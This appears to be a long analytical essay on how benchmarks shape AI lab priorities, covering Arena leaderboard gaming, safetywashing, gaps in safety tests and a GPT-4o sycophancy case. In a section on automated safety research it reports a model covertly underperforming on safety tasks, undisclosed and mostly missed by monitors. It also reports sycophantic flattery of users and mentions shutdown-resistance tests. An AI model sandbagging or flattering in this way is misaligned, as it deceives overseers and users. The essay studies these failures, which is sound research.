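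The identical copies' margins of error can be used for a rough check of these estimates. They were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a developer tested ten equally good versions with that much uncertainty, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average. That is closer to LMArena's estimate than to either of the simulated estimates.

A developer whose versions differ gains more, because it also learns which one voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison objected that keeping the other scores secret encourages developers to game the ranking and hides how well their models usually do. Meta's private tests resemble the tactic described in the section on formal models, in which a lab tries many versions of its usual model without exploring other methods. But nobody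 outside Meta knows how much the 27 versions differed.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether training on questions from the Arena improves a model's results. They trained three versions of one small model, varying only the share of Arena data. They used an AI judge to compare each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

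| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. But there is little reason to expect practice at answering questions in conversation to improve scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A fairer check would use conversations collected outside the Arena. If the gains appeared there too, the Arena data would have taught the model something useful.

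LMArena also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues relied on a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings. That correlation comes from models built in various ways and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try, which is weak evidence of whether it would be right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

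For one question, let c be the number of correct answers in six tries. The chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. Kelly and colleagues multiplied these chances across the four questions in a family, so that a model gets full credit only if it never fails. One mistake has a large effect. A model that answers 23 of a family's 24 tries correctly has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its consistency score for that family is 5/15, or 33%.

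The five most consistent models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%.

Requiring 16 correct answers in a row will lower any score short of 100%, so this drop does not by itself show that labs have neglected reliability. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

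The comparison with people is also more favourable to the models than the title suggests. People scored 90.8% on the original questions, below the leading models' accuracy on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people were, and they selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results don't represent everyday use.

Consistency rose quickly between successive models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, while OpenAI's leading model rose from 83.4% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Neither company could have trained on the finished test, which Google researchers published after these models came out. The companies may have worked on similar questions, though, because Kelly and colleagues drew their categories partly from mistakes people had shared on social media. Even so, these gains count against the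 idea that qualities without a prominent benchmark do not improve.

Some evidence points in the other direction. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that consistency had improved more slowly than accuracy on several agent benchmarks.

The models' difficulty with images looks more like a possible competency trap than their inconsistency does. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and longer reasoning did little to prevent this. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbol problems, but by only 3.1 points on vision. A lab skilled at making models reason longer might keep applying that skill to misread images, where it hardly helps.

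However, vision results varied widely between labs. GPT-6.2 Astra had a consistency score of 90.2% on vision, compared with 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the whole field had been stuck in a competency trap, the leading models should have done about equally badly. A single lab could still be in one, and researchers could check by looking at what its rivals did differently and how much practice that took.

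### Models that guess

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point. If labs work mainly to raise these scores, models might learn to admit ignorance more slowly than they gain knowledge.

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on the questions they fail to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon.

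These differences affect how often users get wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. One that guesses on 59% of the rest gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions, while one that guesses on 4% gives them to less than 2%.

The comparison between Google's two models fits the idea of a lag, because Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on the firm's general index but guessed nearly three times as often. However, one pair of models measured in one season can't show whether guessing has improved more slowly than other abilities. Tracking each lab's rate of guessing over several years would be more informative, because it would show whether the rate fell after customers began to ask about it.

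A competency trap is also an unlikely explanation for the high rates. Google kept guessing low in a leading model, so reducing it doesn't seem to require a method that nobody has practised. Other labs may have given it lower priority, or decided that users prefer an uncertain answer to none. Differences in reasoning effort could also explain some of the gap, since Artificial Analysis tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

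### Tests that keep changing

Akhtar and colleagues recommend dynamic benchmarks, whose organizers regularly add or replace questions. They suggest rotating hidden question sets and collecting new questions that current models get wrong. Their study of 60 benchmarks provides little direct evidence for this advice because they did not statistically compare dynamic benchmarks with fixed ones. They mention a few examples that seem to have lasted well and praise the breadth of BIG-Bench, a large benchmark they excluded from the 60 because it lacked current leaderboard data.

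Chatbot Arena users can ask anything, but some of their questions repeat. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 questions that reached Cohere's models through the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's questions can therefore prepare for some of the next month's. Most questions were new, so the Arena is still harder to memorize than a fixed test, but a lab can learn what kinds of questions Arena users tend to ask.

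Changing the questions also makes models harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of four models on which the questions gradually shifted from one type of task to another. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the ranking with all four kept to the end. The retired model's score reflected only the old mix of questions, which distorted the other models' scores. By their count, the real Arena had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it.

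Unsolved problems have no answers to leak, and FrontierMath Erdős uses a computer program to check each proof. But few subjects have unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. Kelly and colleagues chose a compromise that works in more subjects, publishing 112 of their questions and keeping the other 432 private. They also recommend adding new questions as models improve.

Replacing questions, like replacing whole benchmarks, removes only part of the incumbent's advantage. An organizer could measure that part by keeping a random half of a benchmark fixed and replacing the other half every few months with questions of equal difficulty. A model that did better on the fixed half would probably have a test-specific gain. If challenger methods also ranked higher on the new half, that would mean the old questions had favored the incumbent.

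## Evidence on safety attention: what labs study, report and test

No AI lab publishes a full account of how it divides its staff and computing power between safety and other work. Outsiders have to infer labs' priorities from published material, mainly research papers, benchmark results and system cards (the reports that accompany new models). These can understate or overstate a lab's attention to safety. A lab may do safety work it never publishes, or publish many inexpensive safety studies while using nearly all its computing power to make models more capable.

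### What companies and universities study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out the 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

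Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities', so by this measure companies did not neglect safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each also received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The 16% figure, which appears only in a footnote, is some of the best evidence against the view that competition has driven safety out of company research.

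Companies and universities differed more in what they studied. Companies focused more on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities came to do almost all the research on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table gives their counts for five subjects, along with each count as a share of the group's papers on generative AI.

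| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Of these subjects, only accuracy took up a larger share of company research than of university research. Accuracy covers invented facts and coding errors, which are fairly easy to score, so the difference fits the idea that researchers work more on problems that have metrics. But customers also complain about these errors, and a company would want to fix them even if no benchmark existed.

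The crude keyword search counted a paper as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, and would have missed many papers that tested models on medical exam questions. The study also left out system cards, where labs describe much of their safety testing. A company's counts also depend on its publication policy. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it had started keeping more research from competitors.

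Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to a philosophy inside the labs that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. Either could explain why labs favor pre-release work, even if benchmarks played no role. The risk of lawsuits could also explain it, because it gives companies a reason not to publish evidence that their products have harmed people.

### Which safety results labs report

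Labs report far fewer benchmark scores for safety than for capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, checked the published results for seven leading models on nine entries for capability benchmarks and nine for safety and responsible use. Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and five of 63 possible safety results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two safety results. Similarly, Baack and colleagues found that none of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements they studied addressed bias or safety.

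Stanford HAI warns that the empty entries don't necessarily mean that labs ignore safety, because labs also run internal tests whose results they rarely disclose in a comparable form. Also, most of the survey's nine safety tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a lab that reported a newer test would get no credit. However, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

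Interviews suggest that labs may not rely much on published safety benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people in industry and universities who had developed such benchmarks. Those in industry said that their companies' safety decisions drew on internal tests, user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Some of the five didn't know whether anyone used their published benchmarks. One thought that companies often developed safety benchmarks for public relations.

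If this is typical, published safety benchmarks influence labs much less than published capability benchmarks do. That would protect safety work from some of the problems of leaderboards, since a lab has little reason to tune its models to a test if nobody compares the scores. It would also deprive safety work of the kind of competition that seems to have reduced toxic emissions among rated companies. But five interviews are weak evidence, and the interviewees had mostly worked on topics like mental health, bias and toxic language. Labs might treat published tests for weapons knowledge differently.

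### Safety tests that measure capability

A lab that reports many safety scores may mainly be reporting how capable its models are. To check this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, as Krakauer later did for newer models. The combined score captured about 71% of the variance. They then ranked the same models on each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour, and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the capability ranking. The correlation can range from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical.

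| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising strong models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
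| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. The exceptions included three tests of bias, three sets of jailbreaks, MACHIAVELLI, the sycophancy test, WMDP and one measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The researchers counted a correlation below 0.4 as low. That cut-off is sensible because two unrelated rankings of 26 models would have a correlation above 0.39 or below -0.39 only about one time in twenty.

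WMDP ranks models in almost the reverse order of their capability, so its scores depend on capability as much as those of a test that reproduces the capability ranking. A lab can't improve its WMDP score by training a stronger model, which makes the test hard to misuse as an advertisement. But when two labs' models score differently, the reason may only be that one model knows more in general.

Calibration shows how a small change in scoring can make a safety test measure something else. One common score, the Brier score, is lower for better models. In a simplified form it has two parts:

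average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

where c is the model's stated confidence and a is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first part measures calibration, and the second falls as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, and only 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

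Tests like TruthfulQA could help keep a lab in a competency trap. The lab's usual approach of training larger models on more data also raises the safety score, so the score gives the lab no reason to practise a separate safety method. The lab can also present the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

One objection to dismissing these tests is that a more capable model may really be safer in some ways, for instance because it misunderstands fewer instructions. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers should spend less effort on problems that larger models will solve anyway. This is a reasonable guide for choosing research topics, but a company deciding whether to release today's model still needs to know how often the model misunderstands instructions.

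The other objection is that the 26 models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest open models of 2024. Differences in capability will dominate almost any comparison across such a wide range. The leading labs' models are much closer in capability, so the same safety tests might reveal differences in how the labs trained them.

A larger study supports part of the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same subject. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models released both before and after October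 2024.

The accuracy score on the BBQ benchmark, a widely reported test of bias, behaved more like a test of reasoning. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The passage doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that this score is often the only result on bias in recent commercial releases.

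Refusal tests measure how often a model turns down harmful requests, but a model can score well by turning down nearly everything. Researchers successfully addressed this problem by creating over-refusal tests, which penalize a model for rejecting harmless requests. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, so neither could replace the other. A lab that reports both scores gives readers information that a single capability score would not.

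### Risks that the tests leave out

A safety test can measure what it should and still cover only a small part of what could go wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test for known harms using prompts or triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new ways to cause a known kind of harm. Five cover problems familiar in machine learning but seldom included in safety tests, such as models that fail on unfamiliar data or harm vulnerable groups more than others. Only two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated.

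Some imbalance is inevitable, because no one can write a fixed question about a hazard that no one has thought of. But a lab could mistake good results on a long list of tests for a complete picture of the risks. Only 72 of the benchmarks came with an explicit statement of such gaps.

Most of the tests also give little information about how much harm a failure would cause. In 166 of the 210, the main score is the percentage of results that pass or fail, so a mildly offensive reply can count as much as working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

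Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for how often people make each kind of request:

expected failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual requests, so it failed about seven times as often on the sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm and 5.93% were sexual. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives expected failures on self-harm in about 0.001% of all queries and on sexual content in about 0.9%, roughly 800 times as many. (The review prints a smaller figure for sexual content than its formula produces.) The calculation leaves out severity, and a single failure on self-harm could matter more than hundreds on sexual requests.

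Safety tests for AI agents have different gaps. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 such tests published between April 2023 and March 2026. None was mainly about robustness, which includes whether an agent acts on facts it has invented, whether an early mistake spreads through later steps, and whether the agent behaves the same way when someone rewords its task. None checked whether an agent forgets its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space. Of the 40 tests, 34 used simplified, isolated environments and 24 measured only safety. Those 24 couldn't distinguish a safe agent from one that refused to do anything.

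The difficulty of scoring doesn't explain this pattern well. Checking whether an agent behaves consistently when its task is reworded is relatively easy, and Kelly and colleagues did something similar for ordinary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Tendencies such as scheming or resisting shutdown are much harder to define, yet six of the 40 tests, all from 2025 or 2026, address them. Researchers seem to have built those tests because the behaviour worried them, which counts against the idea that the field attends only to what it can easily measure.

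Safety tests for agents also rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four of these tests and calculated a measure of agreement that is 1 if all the rankings are identical. It came to 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would produce on average. The tests measure different things, so this isn't evidence that any of them is bad, but it means that a lab can look much safer on one than on another.

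*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent tests on the same 18 models. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. But it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge records of other agents' actions. AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a weak model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

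R-Judge's main score has a different flaw. It uses F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a model calls everything unsafe, and a fraction p of the records really are, it gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Labeling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

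Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. Agreement would be expected because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 19 models, but it suggests that narrowly defined safety tests can give consistent results even if no single score measures safety as a whole.

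### When a low score stops being reassuring

Labs used to justify releasing a model partly by showing that it wasn't capable enough to do much harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how they implicitly relied on low benchmark scores for this. If a model failed a biology quiz, for example, it was unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon.

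That argument weakened as scores rose. Lab-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts achieved with internet access. With a score that high, the test can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, since making a weapon requires more than correcting a written procedure.

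A test of dangerous capabilities can stop being useful for showing that a model is safe even before the test is saturated. The best models might score 75%, 85% and 95%, far enough apart to rank them reliably. But if all the scores are too high to show that a model lacks the dangerous capability, the ranking doesn't show which models are safe to release.

Developers' safety documents reflect the change. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known types of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Nobody can write an answer key for weapons that don't exist yet, so the second judgment has to rely more on expert opinion and indirect evidence than the old quizzes did.

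Once a model is capable of causing serious harm, the case for its safety depends on whether safeguards would prevent that harm. Researchers have developed tests that check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and others in which people play the part of a model trying to get around its developers' controls. When Transformer's article appeared, Lawrence Chan, then at METR, considered such tests rudimentary and said they lacked common standards.

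The evidence mostly suggests that labs were not in a competency trap in their safety testing. A lab in such a trap would have kept running its biology quizzes mainly because its staff had become good at writing and grading them. Labs had already added expert red-teaming and studies of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, although these are slower and more expensive than quizzes.

Cost may now limit safety testing more than not knowing how to score an ability. Axios reported in July 2026 that clients had asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million. The company would also have to bid against governments that want the flaws for their own use.

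Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Chan added that companies give them access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are assessing. They would face that pressure even with better benchmarks.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Labs have begun using AI agents for safety research, and the best-documented projects all involve problems where results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face a similar problem when supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Anthropic reports that nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on the problem and reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers. The work cost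 about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Other projects have used agents to correct specific faults in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on several safety benchmarks at once, and revised them. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

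The agents significantly reduced all ten failures. Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better than theirs. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The two sides had unequal practice, which weakens this comparison and is a recurring problem in the subject of competency traps. The agents improved their methods through repeated testing, whereas the researchers had a working day at most, and some might have done much better with a month. However, giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that a lack of good initial ideas wasn't holding them back.

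The improvements from the best methods carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. But these checks covered only failures that people had already identified.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated testing can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but can't reveal that something is missing from the list. Gaikwad compares this with cryptography, where academics judged systems for about two decades by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, the security researcher Ross Anderson examined cash machine fraud and found that nearly all of it came from faulty equipment, bad procedures and mistakes in how banks used the systems. More powerful mathematical attacks would not have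 revealed these weaknesses.

In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave one open model the same 75 harmful requests in English and in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the other languages combined, or about 9% of those attempts. An English-only benchmark would have missed the problem. The experiment relied on machine translation and an automatic judge, so the exact rate is uncertain. The test took about two hours on a personal computer, so the gap is easy to measure once someone thinks of it.

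Research that has no agreed score requires judgment about which projects are worth doing, and models are worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least 60% in about one attempt in 25, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any judgment. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, they scored near or below chance.

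OpenAI found a different problem with handing safety research to models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI gave models matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, without disclosing that it was holding back. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

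The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of these. The company didn't find the exact cause, and its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. If the same thing happened in real projects, a lab could assign equal numbers of agents to safety and capabilities and get noticeably less safety research. The difference would not show up in counts of staff and computing power.

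### Whether scores draw work away from other problems

The clearest sign that safety research favors what people can score is the choice of problems for automated research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment research, so they study failures that public benchmarks already measure. This was a sensible way to design an experiment, but if labs choose their larger projects for the same reason, automation will make progress easier only on the failures that already have benchmarks.

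Using agents to research problems with clear scores could increase or reduce the attention that labs give to problems without them. Wen and colleagues start from the premise that human researchers have more promising directions than they have time to pursue. If agents take over the scored problems, people will have more time for the others. But a lab might equally do more scored research because it is cheap and quickly produces results that look good in a report. March's argument about exploitation suggests the second outcome, unless managers protect the time that researchers gain. No lab has published the figures that would show which is happening.

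Safety research has arguably suffered from too little measurement. Ren and colleagues found that intuitive arguments were a poor guide to which safety tests were distinct from capability. For example, people could plausibly argue that resistance to adversarial inputs would come automatically with better models, or that it never would. The data showed that this depended on the kind of attack. Scores on older tests built from misleading or altered text tracked capability closely, while scores on jailbreak tests did not.

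New measurements have also exposed mistakes in earlier ones. Researchers built over-refusal tests because they saw that refusal scores rewarded excessive caution. OpenAI was able to detect its model's weaker work on safety by comparing graded results on matched tasks, after its monitors had missed most of that weaker work. People can agree that a model shouldn't lie about whether it has finished a job, even if Lotfi and colleagues are right that people will never agree on a complete definition of safety.

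These examples are evidence that scores can help with the problems they cover, but the worry is that they draw attention away from other problems. Researchers could test this by comparing the staff time and computing power spent on equally serious safety problems before and after one of them gets an accepted score, if they have records of both. If work on the newly scored problem grew while work on the others shrank, the score probably drew attention away from the others. That would be much less likely if work on all of the problems grew, or if the lab had expanded its work on the scored problem before the score appeared.

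Published papers can't replace these records. Suppose 16 of a lab's 100 papers are about safety, but the average safety paper uses a twentieth as much computing power as the average non-safety paper. Safety would then receive less than 1% of the computing power behind the lab's papers. The true fraction could be much higher than a twentieth, especially where safety work involves retraining a large model. A lab could settle the question without revealing its methods by publishing the share of its staff time and computing power that went to each broad safety problem, and its rules for classifying work that served both safety and capability.

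## Case reports of decisions inside AI labs

Papers and test results rarely show what people at a lab knew when they made a decision, or which warnings they set aside. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of one such decision after an update to ChatGPT went wrong in April 2025.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

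The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence. One was an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

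| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality | Generally good results |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model behaves in practice | Some felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Included no test for sycophancy |

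OpenAI discussed whether to hold back the update solely because of the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial liked it, and said a week later that this had been the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

The trial was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it largely by users' approval, so users who enjoyed the flattery would have counted in the model's favour in both training and the trial. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That fits Levinthal and March's point that learning from experience favours what works in the short term.

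It is less clear that OpenAI should have followed its testers. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of them harmful, and testers question four of the harmful ones and 19 of the others. Only four of the 23 updates they question, about 17%, are harmful. Blocking all 23 would hold back 19 harmless updates, though the company might reasonably test them for another week. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well.

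The case best supports the claim that safety problems without good metrics lose attention. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not produced a test that the company used before a release. A test alone would not have been enough. OpenAI did measure hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

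The case also shows measured results deciding a release, which is part of the claim that scores influence what labs do. But these were private measures of what users liked, and OpenAI doesn't mention a leaderboard in its accounts. It also doesn't describe a better training method that it had passed over, so the case is no evidence of a competency trap. OpenAI reversed the decision within days because it still had the old version, whereas a lab that had neglected a method for years could not regain its skill with that method so quickly.

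Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add more metrics to its release process, in the form of sycophancy tests. It also said it would let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI made these promises within a week of the failure. A better test of them would be whether it holds back a later update that testers dislike even though it scores well.

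### How much of recent progress is exploration

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This counts against Koch and Peterson's fear that benchmarks would confine labs to enlarging their existing models, because better scores should then have come mostly from more computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this total covers every stage of training, though the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models.

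However, algorithmic progress can be exploration, such as inventing a new way to train a model, or exploitation, such as finding a slightly better setting for the old one. Looking separately at the two main stages of training helps to tell exploration from exploitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, it learns by trial and error.

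Labs measure pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For N tokens of text that the model has not seen,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. Converted back into a typical probability for the right token, these are 37%, 40% and 47%.

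Researchers at METR used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate how quickly pretraining loss was falling (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take just under one at the later rate.

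This looks more like refinement than exploration, although the published figures aren't enough to be sure. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so adding more code to the training data could improve the figure more than it improved the model's predictions of other text. The graph also doesn't show how much computing power each model used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. He doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little unseen data for the test.

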